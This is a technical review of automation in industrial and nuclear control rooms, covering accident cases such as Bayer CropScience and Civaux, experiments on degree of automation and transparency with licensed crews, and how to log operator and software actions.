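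The temperature stays constant for five hours, then rises 15 degrees in 82 minutes. An operator who responds to the alarm at 07:33 will probably look for a recent cause, although the fault began five and a half hours earlier. A real reactor would take time to warm up, which would delay the rise, but an exothermic reaction would also speed up as it warmed.

Switching to manual control can expose the fault suddenly. Suppose the new operator follows Bainbridge's advice at 06:00, takes the loop into manual for practice and sets the valve to its usual 50 percent. The reactor now gets only 60 percent of the cooling it needs at 60 °C. Its temperature would settle at about 87 °C, but the SIS trips the reactor before it gets that hot. The operator would naturally blame the switch to manual, but the switch only revealed a fault that the automation had been masking by opening the valve much further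 than usual.

The repair can cause another surprise. While the valve is saturated, a badly configured controller keeps adding to its integral term. Once someone clears the strainer, that term may hold the valve fully open long after the reactor returns to 60 °C, so the reactor gets too cold.

An alarm set at 70 percent valve opening would have signaled the fault at about 04:50, more than two hours before the temperature changed. But a valve also opens further for legitimate reasons, such as warmer cooling water or a higher feed rate, so a fixed threshold would sometimes cause false alarms. A better alarm would compare the opening with the value expected for the current conditions.

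### Symptoms that appear elsewhere, or much later

When control loops and equipment affect one another, a fault can show up far from its cause. This happened in the days before the 2008 explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. Operators crystallised it from a mixture of solvents and separated the crystals in centrifuges. During the restart, a missing valve on one line and a broken valve on another upset the solvent mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. The operators found no crystals in the centrifuges, which kept stopping on high-level alarms. A faulty relay was also stopping the centrifuges whenever both ran at once. The operators thought the two problems were linked, bypassed the high-level trip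 and ran the centrifuges by hand. The dissolved methomyl continued to the next stage.

Delay makes such connections harder to see. The French Ministry of Ecology points out that the effect of a command may appear on the displays only hours after the operator's shift has ended, so the operator never learns from it. At Bayer, an operator opened the feed valve to the vessel at about 04:00. The flow was so low that filling the vessel halfway would have taken more than 24 hours. The vessel burst that evening, about eighteen and a half hours and two shift changes after the valve was opened.

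### Refinery operators and predictive control

An ordinary controller moves one valve to control one variable. A model-based predictive controller uses a model of the process to forecast many variables at once, then moves several setpoints or valves together. It is usually also designed to run the plant as profitably as possible within limits that operators and engineers set.

Suppose an operator lowers the maximum steam flow to a distillation column. The controller may respond by cutting the feed, because the column can no longer separate as much material, and may also change the pressure. To tell whether these changes are correct, the operator has to know which limits are constraining the controller and what it predicts will happen next, but a display of only the current values shows neither.

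In a 2000 study of petrochemical refinery operators, Jamieson and Guerlain found that operators had trouble working out why a predictive controller made its moves, and therefore when to step in. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues later designed a display to make the controller's logic easier to follow. A field study like this can identify what confuses operators, but not how often the confusion causes harm.

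Poor feedback explains operators' difficulty better than mode confusion does, because an operator may know which mode the controller is in and still not understand its moves. An operator who misunderstands the controller may also make things worse, for example by narrowing the limits until it can hardly move anything. The controller then stays on, but the plant loses most of the controller's benefit, and the next operator may wonder why it isn't responding.

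### Correct responses to false readings

A controller with a faulty sensor can work as designed and still cause an accident. The air-separation plant in Nanjing was one example, and the French Ministry of Ecology describes others. In 2005, one of two pressure sensors at the outlet of some furnaces was out of calibration. The control system responded to its reading by closing a gas outlet valve, and 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped in ten minutes. An employee who lived next to the site noticed the cloud and told the guards. The control room had no alarm for that pressure and no way to compare the two sensors. The plant later added an alarm for differences between their readings.

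Disconnecting a sensor can be as dangerous as relying on a faulty one. At another French plant in 2006, technicians disconnected a defective pressure sensor for maintenance. The control system opened a steam valve in response, presumably because it treated the missing signal as low pressure. The equipment heated from 24 to 120 °C in half an hour and leaked sulphur dichloride, which reacts with moisture to form hydrogen chloride. The downstream unit was idle for 18 days.

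Operators are also more likely to miss a fault in automation that has been reliable. The ministry cites a 1997 study in which people detected an automated system's defects 40 percent of the time when it had been consistently reliable, and 70 percent when it had been erratic. In a 2007 accident, despite repeated pressure alarms, operators trusted a scale that showed 132 tonnes in a 150-tonne tank. The tank's rupture disk had burst, and material kept flowing into the tank for another hour.

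### The leak at Civaux 1

On 12 May 1998, a pipe 25 centimetres across cracked at the N4 reactor Civaux 1 during a shutdown. The reactor had operated for only six months. According to Global Chance, repeated temperature changes had fatigued the metal, and 30 cubic metres of water an hour leaked from the primary cooling circuit. The crew needed ten hours to isolate the leak. The incident was rated level 2 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs up to 7.

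The control room was unusual for its time. Nuclear Engineering International describes an entirely computer-based interface that operators used in both normal and accident conditions. In this incident, the crew lost time by working outside the computerised procedure. Drawing on a 2000 paper by Tasset and Labarthe, Fernandes and colleagues report that crews had difficulty understanding the logic of the N4 procedures. Tasset and Labarthe still considered the approach successful overall.

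Automation surprise explains little of this. Metal fatigue caused the leak, and no display or procedure would have prevented it. The procedure system may have lengthened the ten-hour response, but neither account separates that delay from the time the crew needed to find and isolate a leak in a complicated circuit.

It is also unclear whether the system surprised anyone. The crew apparently knew what they wanted to do, but their tool did not support it. Better feedback about the software's mode would not have fixed this design fault, which is serious in an emergency.

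### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

The Bayer explosion is a harder test because the plant had just installed a new control system and its operators misread what was happening. The vessel that exploded, the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl by heating it in solvent. The written procedure required operators to fill the vessel to about 30 percent with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste, because hot solvent dilutes the methomyl and breaks it down as fast as it arrives. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

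On 28 August 2008, operators fed waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. They had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. Because of the trouble with the crystals, the waste contained up to 40 percent methomyl instead of the usual 22. The methomyl built up until it began to decompose out of control, and the vessel burst at 22:33, killing two employees.

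Three events that evening look like automation surprises, but none of them explains the explosion.

The heater's steam valve was shut, and decomposing chemicals were heating the vessel. The board operator (the plant's name for the control-room operator) had set the vessel to heat automatically, so when he saw it warm up, he concluded that the heater was working. The recorded data also showed a steam flow that did not exist. The operator was wrong about the state of the plant, but nothing surprised him because the temperature rose much as he expected.

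The second event fits the definition better. At 22:21, as the control system changed from heating to cooling, it closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler and stopped all circulation. Someone had changed the control scheme during the upgrade without documenting it, so no operator could have expected this. However, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and Bayer both concluded that the cooler could not have stopped the reaction even at full flow.

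The third was the high-pressure alarm at about 22:25. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a common problem with the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to look. They were close to the vessel when it burst. Investigators later learned that the new vent pipe had not been in service long enough to clog. Sense-making accounts for this decision well, because the operator tried the explanation that had usually been right. It helps to explain why the two colleagues were near the vessel, but by then the reaction was already out of control.

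The deliberate bypassing of interlocks explains more. The heater could reach only about 130 °C, so some operators were used to bypassing the temperature interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and letting the reaction supply the remaining heat, which had always worked. Supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could do such things during startup. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, investigators had recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks.

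Managers also assumed that operators who had used the new control system on a neighbouring unit did not need formal training for this one. But some measurements now appeared in different units, and the operators had to tape conversion sheets to the console. One said of the solvent settings, "we were pretty much guessing". The board thinks proper training might have helped them recognise the solvent problem much sooner.

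Naderpour, Nazir and Lu, in *The Role of Situation Awareness in Accidents of Large-scale Technological Systems*, focused more on what the operators could perceive and understand. Three human-factors analysts applied a list of situation-awareness errors to the board's report. They concluded that the data were on the screens but very hard to pick out, because routine tasks required moving between several displays. They also listed four possible errors of understanding, including a mental model carried over from the neighbouring unit.

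This is a fair description of a bad interface, but it overstates the interface's role in the accident. No screen showed how much methomyl was in the feed, because the plant had no point for sampling it. Laboratory results from an earlier stage showed up to eight times the permitted concentration, but nobody reviewed them. Naderpour and colleagues also discuss the poor communication between shifts, which fits the evidence better. A better screen would probably have helped with the solvents, but the operators would still have had a heater that didn't reach its target and an easy way around the interlock.

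Poor management therefore explains most of this accident. Managers allowed the restart before anyone had properly tested the equipment, and they had removed the supervisors who might have noticed the bypassing. The only technical adviser assigned to the restart had gone home by the evening.

### The French accident review

The French Ministry of Ecology reviewed 325 accidents in France up to the end of 2012 that involved the information-processing part of an automated system, including the people who supervise it from a control room. In 50 of them, the problem was missing or insufficient automation. Of the other 275, the ministry attributes 173 (63 percent) to monitoring errors and 102 to failed or malfunctioning components.

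Half of the monitoring errors were failures to perceive something, and in nearly 80 percent of those, the operator did not have the necessary information. So the operator lacked needed information in about two-fifths of all the monitoring errors, even though the term suggests inattention.

The category closest to automation surprise is the interpretation error, in which operators had the information but misunderstood the state of the process. Interpretation errors made up just over a quarter of the monitoring errors, or about a sixth of the 275 accidents. They are not a count of surprises, because they include cases where operators were overwhelmed by alarms or had never learned the process. Some surprises may also be among the component failures, more than half of which were malfunctions that left the system partly working and were difficult to detect.

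Even automation that doesn't behave confusingly can weaken operators' understanding of a process. Before one power station automated its turbine startup, staff spent several days checking filters and temperatures and listening for vibration. They gradually stopped doing this after the change. During a restart in 2002, the oil temperature rose abnormally for about 12 hours without anyone noticing, and the oil caught fire.

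The ministry identified 314 root causes, because an accident can have several. It attributes 45 percent to the specification and design of the automated system and 46 percent to its operation, including training, work organisation and maintenance. Programming alone accounts for 20 percent. In one ammonia release, for example, engineers had forgotten to transfer a flow setting to a new control system. The remedy was to check the program, even though the operators may also have been surprised.

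The sample leaves out every surprise that an operator caught in time, and the ministry warns that some industries report more fully than others. The yearly number of accidents tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012, but the ministry suggests that the spread of centralised control might explain this. Without knowing how many plants were automated, nobody can tell from these figures whether automation became more dangerous. However, more than half the accidents happened outside normal running, when people and automation most often hand tasks to each other.

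### Sorting automation failures

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a failure of automation. In Nanjing, the controller worked but its measurement was wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), argue that it is too narrow to count only breakdowns of the automation itself, and too broad to include every human misconception about it. Two commentaries describe their groups:

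- **Elementary automation failures**, in which the automation itself breaks down. A defective electronic card that disabled gas detection at a French cosmetics plant would qualify.
- **Systemic automation failures**, in which the automation works as designed but another part of the system lets it down, for example by supplying false data. The French furnaces belong here, as do the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which began with a failed sensor.
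- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns**, such as a loop that holds 63 °C when its operator expects 60.
- **Human and organisational slips or misconceptions**, which Skraaning and Jamieson do not count as challenges caused by automation.

The second group is the most useful addition, because a test that only switches the automation off would never reveal such a failure. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke fully endorses it but questions leaving out the fourth group. A misconception may come from the design, as when a carmaker names a driver-assistance feature "autopilot", or from training that does not match the automation. She would also study how the whole system of people and machines responds to a failure, because it is hard to isolate one operator and one piece of automation from everything around them.

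She cites an experiment with three-member teams that controlled a simulated drone. When a display failed, team members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. In other runs, a researcher played an AI team member that made mistakes. The others kept repeating their requests or gave up and moved on to the next target. Some thought they must be at fault, because the AI should know the task better than they did. If control-room operators reacted the same way, they might handle a failed gauge well but a mistaken AI agent badly.

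Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that the field needs a classification to make progress. Her strongest objection is that labels affect where blame falls. After an accident, "automation failure" leads people to inspect the technology, while "human performance challenges" leads them to inspect the operator. Neither label draws much attention to the organisation's responsibility. She also asks who decides that a design is "overly complex", and whether operators unfamiliar with the automation had poor training or an interface that was hard to learn.

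The Bayer accident supports her last point, since the operators had both. It also fits every group, as it involved a faulty relay, a false steam reading, screens that were hard to use, and bypassed interlocks. An investigator who had to choose one group would leave out most of the explanation. Chiou suggests labels that can overlap, which would bring together the people responsible for each part of the system to fix it. A plant could use the overlapping groups as a checklist for testing new automation, including tests with a false sensor reading and a bypassed interlock.

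## Experiments on degree of automation, transparency and operator performance

Unlike accident reviews, experiments can show whether a different design would have helped the operators, if similar crews face the same fault with different designs. Researchers have tested two common claims this way. The first is that more automation improves routine running but makes failures harder to handle. The second is that operators perform better when they can see what the automation is doing.

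### The lumberjack effect

Researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the cooling-pump example, software could report that P-1 has tripped, work out that the reactor is losing cooling, recommend starting P-2, or start P-2 itself. Automating a later stage, or more of the same stage, counts as a higher degree of automation. This definition gives no ranking when one system does more at an early stage and another does more at a late one.

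The first claim is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as the automation works. When it fails, performance should drop further than it would have with less automation, partly because operators have lost situation awareness.

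In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors tested this with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every increase in automation raised the measure and −1 if every increase lowered it.

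| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The findings behind the other three averages vary a lot between experiments. For example, two experiments found that more automation strongly increased workload, and two found that it improved situation awareness.

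The drop in performance after a breakdown looked much steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90. The meta-analysis advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they might have to take over. This advice is sensible, but the correlation rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments of this kind seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both experiments.

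Ranks also discard the size of an effect, which is needed to choose a design for a plant. Suppose a more automated pump changeover saves two minutes when it works and adds ten when it fails. It saves time on average unless it fails more than once in six changeovers. But in the HV-2 job the operator has only three minutes to spare, so a ten-minute delay would trip the reactor. Even a rare failure could therefore outweigh many small savings, and a correlation of −0.34 does not show whether it would.

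### From students to licensed operators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology object to applying these results to control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They list the scores for those four and add an experiment of their own.

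| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes | −0.82 | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several drones | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |
| Licensed nuclear operators (the added experiment) | 0 | +1 |

These results mostly do not match the pattern in the meta-analysis. But a zero in the table can mean either that automation made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and the other drone experiment had three in each condition. Only the controllers, the pilots and the nuclear operators were doing their own jobs, so the table contains little evidence about experts.

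*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the nuclear experiment in full. The experiment used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. The data are old. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, dates the experiment to 2002.

Eight crews of three each worked with four versions of a procedure system, one manual and three with increasing automation. Each crew worked through four variants of one scenario, randomly assigned to the versions. The scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not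 met. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to stop the loss of coolant. A second disturbance and then an automatic reactor trip activated the relief system again, so the problem with the stuck valve recurred.

| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time and task performance | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher |
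| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of being "out of the loop" | More difficulty |

The increase in situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack prediction. The test for any difference among the four versions was borderline (*p* = 0.05), but a steady upward trend accounted for about 30 percent of the variation that the test considered. The operators' own ratings showed the opposite pattern, and those differences were statistically clearer.

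### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and his co-authors welcomed the use of real crews but thought the experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the relief valve stuck while the procedure system worked as designed. A working system that helps with faults might well improve fault handling, so a null result is weak evidence about what happens when the system disappears or gives wrong advice.

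The same distinction applies to P-2. If HV-2 is shut and the software correctly blocks the pump start, the fault is in the plant and the software is helping the operator. If the software registers the shut valve as open and recommends the start, the operator has to overrule it. The lumberjack effect mainly concerns the second case. Plants also often face the first, where automation stops because of something outside it, and Jamieson and Skraaning's result is relevant there.

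The stuck valve is harder to classify than either side suggests. In their earlier comparison with the meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning classified the experiment's performance result as "routine", but the 2020 paper treats it as performance during a failure. Wickens and colleagues also note that the paper reports no separate measure of routine performance, so it cannot show a trade-off between routine and failure performance even if one exists.

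The measure of situation awareness is also doubtful. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. And because the ratings came after the scenario, a crew that was confused for ten minutes and then worked everything out could still score well. Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method to avoid freezing the simulator for questions, which is reasonable in a realistic exercise. But a good score is weak evidence that the crew knew the plant's state when the valve stuck.

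The remaining objections concern the operators' ratings and the number of crews. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight, since operators were asked directly about being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. Either explanation is possible, and a few weeks of practice before the test might have shown which was right.

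Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They calculated a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect in the larger data set, though that figure depends on the assumed effect size. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, they remained sceptical of the lumberjack effect in complex work.

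Later critics also argued that after the first stuck valve, a crew would probably expect another. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that many crews never found the block-valve solution or were slow to apply it, so the fault had not become easy with repetition. Critics also suggested that the procedure system was unusually transparent, which could have protected operators from the effects of higher automation.

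Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the meta-analysis's findings cannot be assumed to apply to licensed crews, but not that such crews are immune to the effects it reports. The AP1000 pilot study tested the kind of failure missing from their experiments but did not compare degrees of automation.

### What a fair test would need

A better experiment would use licensed crews, compare at least two degrees of automation, and measure operator performance during both routine operation and failures. The automation should fail in more than one way, such as stopping without warning, giving wrong advice or acting on a false reading. In a test based on P-2, one version of the software could recommend starting the pump and wait for approval, while the other starts it unless the operator objects. In the failure run, both versions would wrongly treat HV-2 as open.

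The researchers should ask what the crew knows at the moment of failure, before anyone has had time to work out what happened. Crews should have other work to do, since control-room operators rarely watch only one procedure. The crews should also have used the automation long enough to know how it usually behaves.

Testing how operators respond to a rare failure requires many crews. A crew that has just met one failure will look for the next, so each crew can give only one observation of a real surprise, and different crews must test each version. A simple comparison of two versions needs about 17 crews for each, or 102 operators in crews of three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between crews, which is a large effect. For an effect half as large, it needs about 64 crews for each version, or 384 operators. No single plant could supply that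 many operators, so a convincing test would probably need several training centres to run the same scenario and pool their results.

### Trouble with counting degrees

Even a large experiment needs a way to decide which condition has more automation. This is easy when one procedure system has four settings, but much harder for a whole plant, where hundreds of automatic devices act at different times.

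Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 simulator experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the classification by counting how many controllers, protections and automatic sequences had been active and for how long, then subtracting the work that people had done by hand. Depending on the formula, they could arrive at almost any classification of a scenario.

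Aviation and drilling have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined the levels as a strict ranking. Pilots can combine an autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management computer in many ways, and these combinations did not fit such a ranking. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

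Degree of automation can still be a useful concept for a single function. A system that recommends starting P-2 is different from one that starts it, and a plant can test one against the other. But an operator or regulator can predict very little from a claim such as "this control room is 70 percent automated."

### Consent, exception and procedure automation

Some experiments compare levels of automation for a single procedure or task, which is closer to the choice a plant has to make. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (2025) tested students on a simulated nuclear emergency. Each student worked alone and used two versions of a computer-based procedure, one in which the automation acted by consent and one in which it acted by exception. They also did a side task, which measured how much attention the procedure left free.

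| Measure | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 22.2 | 25.4 |
| Time pressure, out of 100 | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Side task accuracy | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Side task reaction time | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Students felt more time pressure under management by exception than under management by consent, but they reacted faster to the side task. No other differences were statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that under management by exception the software sets the pace, but the operator no longer has to approve each action. If so, a higher degree of automation may reduce operators' work without making them calmer.

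The students also reported less workload with automation by consent than students in an earlier experiment reported without automation (22.5 against 30.9, in a slightly different sample). The comparison is weak because the earlier students worked in crews of three, and their steps were grouped by type instead of following the natural order of the procedure.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, simulated the control of a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to boil water. They compared several degrees of automation and found the best combined results with "consensual operation" and "high automation". However, a combined score can favor a fast design that leaves the operator poorly informed if speed is weighted heavily, so plant managers would want to see the separate measures before relying on the ranking.

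The evidence from experienced people is also mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed another experiment from 2002, on a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. Judging from the statistics, there appear to have been only about six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

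Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators were still in the loop. After experts had examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. That is reassuring about automated startup, but every run was highly automated, so the experiment offered no comparison with lower degrees of automation.

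### How far each kind of participant can be trusted

Students are useful participants because researchers can recruit enough of them to detect modest effects and can control how much they practise. They suit questions about basic limits, such as whether setting the pace affects time pressure. They are poor substitutes for operators who know the plant, because without the automation a student knows almost nothing about the task. An operator may recognise a familiar fault from three readings and know which valve to close.

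Simplified simulators can make a takeover look easier than it is. When the only task is to keep one value on target, a breakdown is obvious and the operator only has to take over. In a real control room, the operator may first have to discover that the automation has failed, then decide whether the plant has failed too. Simplified simulators can also make the loss of automation look worse than it is, because they lack the colleagues, alarm systems and paper procedures that operators could otherwise fall back on.

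Full simulators with licensed crews avoid many of these problems, and their results should count for more in a decision about a control room. But crews are scarce, so the studies are small. The scenarios are complex enough that crews handle them differently, which adds variation and hides effects. Operators also expect something to go wrong when they come to a simulator.

A plant can partly offset these weaknesses by using the methods in sequence. It could test several screen designs on students, drop the ones that confuse them, and use its limited time with licensed crews to test the best two. It should not install a design in the control room based on student results alone.

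### Two opposite meanings of transparency

The second claim is that operators do better when automation is transparent, meaning that they can see what it is doing. The term is confusing because it has two opposite meanings, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. "Seeing-into" transparency shows people the automation's goals, activities, limits and effects. "Seeing-through" transparency makes the automation so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task. Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the first kind "apparency", which is clearer but has not caught on.

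Automation that acts without explanation suits some machines. A car's electronic stability control corrects a skid this way, and a driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. But it is dangerous when people may have to step in. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down worked in the background, and when a faulty sensor triggered it, the pilots had to fight a system that their manual did not mention and that they had never been told about.

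Many ordinary control loops have seeing-through transparency by accident, such as the temperature loop that masked the clogged strainer. The operator needed to know that its valve was open much further than usual, but not about every small movement. So a designer has to decide what operators normally don't need to see and which conditions should bring it to their attention.

### Three experiments with licensed crews

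*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested seeing-into transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, including interlocks and controllers, devices that keep measurements within operating or safety limits, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. The displays showed operators what this automation was doing, and this transparency improved the crews' performance in both experiments.

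In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedure and separate displays showed what this "agent" was doing, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can compensate for the hidden influence of component-level automation, and they warn designers not to assume that it will do the same for automation that runs procedures.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for a semi-automated plant, because it comes from real crews doing realistic work. The experiments also separate types of automation roughly as such plants do. The BPCS and its interlocks resemble the automation in the first two experiments, while software that proposes and carries out a procedure resembles the automation in the third.

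### Why the benefit may have disappeared

One possible reason is the amount of information. A display can explain an interlock in a few words next to the valve it controls, such as "held shut, high level in tank". A procedure agent has a current step, a next step, conditions it is waiting for and reasons for its choices, all of which keep changing. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment, apparently the third of the three, as evidence that displays of this information can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

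Where information about the automation is displayed may also matter. Information about a component can be shown on the diagram where the operator is already looking. A dedicated agent display is another screen to check, and reading about the automation takes time away from watching the plant. The eye-tracking results from the formaldehyde simulator may reflect a similar drawback.

The operators' role had changed too. An operator who controls the plant can use a note about an interlock at once, for example to choose a different valve, but one who supervises an agent may have no use for it until something goes wrong. If the agent performs well for the whole run, there is little room for even a very good display to improve the result.

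The experiments cannot separate these reasons, because the third experiment changed both the type of automation and the type of display. The 2009 experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, and its operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant. A cleaner test would keep the procedure agent the same and move its messages from a separate screen to the equipment diagram. If performance improved, the display was at fault. Otherwise, designers would have better reason to think that supervising an agent is a different problem.

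### The SAT model

Much of the work on transparent agents follows the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which US military researchers developed. The model has three levels of information. For P-2 they might read as follows:

- **Goal and action:** start P-2 to restore cooling.
- **Reasoning:** P-1 has tripped, and PG-2 read 2 bar after the field operator opened HV-2.
- **Prediction and uncertainty:** flow should pass 40 m³ an hour within 30 seconds; no sensor confirms that HV-2 is fully open.

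This model is a useful checklist for an approval screen, but there is only weak support for the theory that more levels improve performance. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model and found that task performance and trust sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak or insignificant. Although the model is named after situation awareness, three of the experiments did not report it, one found small improvements and another found none.

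Designers also assigned the same kind of information to different levels of the model, sometimes within a single display, so two experiments on "level 2" might have shown people quite different things. Skraaning and colleagues add that a control condition without the transparency information would make the tests more thorough.

Few of these experiments resemble control-room work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, counts six studies, or 35 percent of its sample, in which people responded to an agent's proposals, the closest match to an approval gate. Several asked participants to choose between plans for unmanned vehicles, and one asked them to accept or reject advice for keeping aircraft apart. Participants could often check a plan against stated criteria such as speed or fuel, whereas an operator deciding on P-2 has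 to judge a handwheel that nobody in the control room can see.

### Displays for software that runs procedures

Skraaning and colleagues describe three levels of understanding that a plant could aim for. Operators may fully understand how the automation works, get a simplified account that is good enough to justify its decisions, or see nothing of how it works. Full understanding is realistic for an interlock, but even the developers of a language model that drafts a recovery plan don't fully understand how it works, so a simplified account is the best an operator can expect.

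A simplified account can encourage over-reliance, particularly if the model writes it. Details that software can take directly from the plant or the procedure, such as the exact command and any unconfirmed condition, are safer because an operator can check them against other evidence.

Given the three experiments, designers should place as much of this information as possible beside the equipment. The display could label the symbol for P-2 "start blocked, HV-2 not confirmed" and show the time left before a trip next to the reactor temperature. The procedure screen would then need only the current step, the next command and whatever the software is waiting for. Operators could open further reasoning with one click.

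Nobody has shown that this layout works for procedure automation, so a plant should test it with its own crews, including runs in which the software is wrong. The test should measure whether operators stop P-2 from starting when HV-2 is shut, rather than whether they liked the explanation, because operators' opinions did not match their measured performance in the 2002 experiment.

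## Logs of changes, and what law and standards require

Once P-2 is running, the control-room operator needs to know what has just changed, and the next shift needs to know what is unfinished. If the reactor trips anyway, an investigator will want a complete account. One set of records can serve all three, but a file that suits the investigator may be almost useless to an operator watching a reactor warm up.

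### What a useful record holds

A log entry should let someone who was not there work out what happened and why. For a command, it needs the time, the state of the plant, the proposal, the evidence and checks behind it, the approver's name, the old and new values, the command the software sent, and the measured result. The ADMIT action record covers only the part before the action.

The old value is easy to leave out, but without it an entry such as "feed setpoint 80 percent" doesn't show whether someone raised or cut the feed. The command and the result need separate fields because a valve may accept a command and not move. The log should also include refused and expired proposals, since without them nobody can work out how often operators refuse or whether they were right to.

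If a language model made the proposal, the log should hold the model's exact input text, its output text and its version, because running the model again may produce a different answer. The first release of ADMITBench does not save the random seeds that would help someone repeat a run, so Misra and colleagues tell users to document them separately.

A manual action usually involves two people and two times. The field operator opens HV-2, and the control-room operator enters the report a little later. If the log keeps only the time of entry, P-2 may appear to have started before anyone opened its suction valve.

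The log below continues the example in which P-1 trips at 14:00 and the reactor warms by 0.5 °C a minute. A is the control-room operator and B is the field operator.

| Time | Reactor | Change or decision | Source and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 60.0 °C | P-1: running → tripped | BPCS |
| 14:00 | 60.0 °C | P-2 start: allowed → blocked | Procedure software |
| 14:01 | 60.5 °C | A sends B the HV-2 instruction, revision 4 | B repeats the tag and the action |
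| 14:07 | 63.5 °C | None; PG-2 at 0.2 bar | B finds the right tag, no locks and no leaks; reports this at 14:10 |
| 14:09 | 64.5 °C | HV-2: believed shut → reported fully open | B sees the stem rise; no sensor; A enters the report at 14:10 |
| 14:10 | 65.0 °C | PG-2: 0.2 → 2.0 bar | B reads the local gauge |
| 14:11 | 65.5 °C | Software proposes one start of P-2 and replaces the block with an approval request | Steps 1 to 7 complete; trip expected at 14:30 without action |
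| 14:12 | 66.0 °C | A approves the start | Recheck finds P-2 stopped and available, reactor below 72.5 °C |
| 14:12 | 66.0 °C | P-2: stopped → running | One start command; motor signal |
| 14:12 | 66.0 °C | FT-2: 0 → 45 m³ an hour | Flow meter, within 30 seconds |
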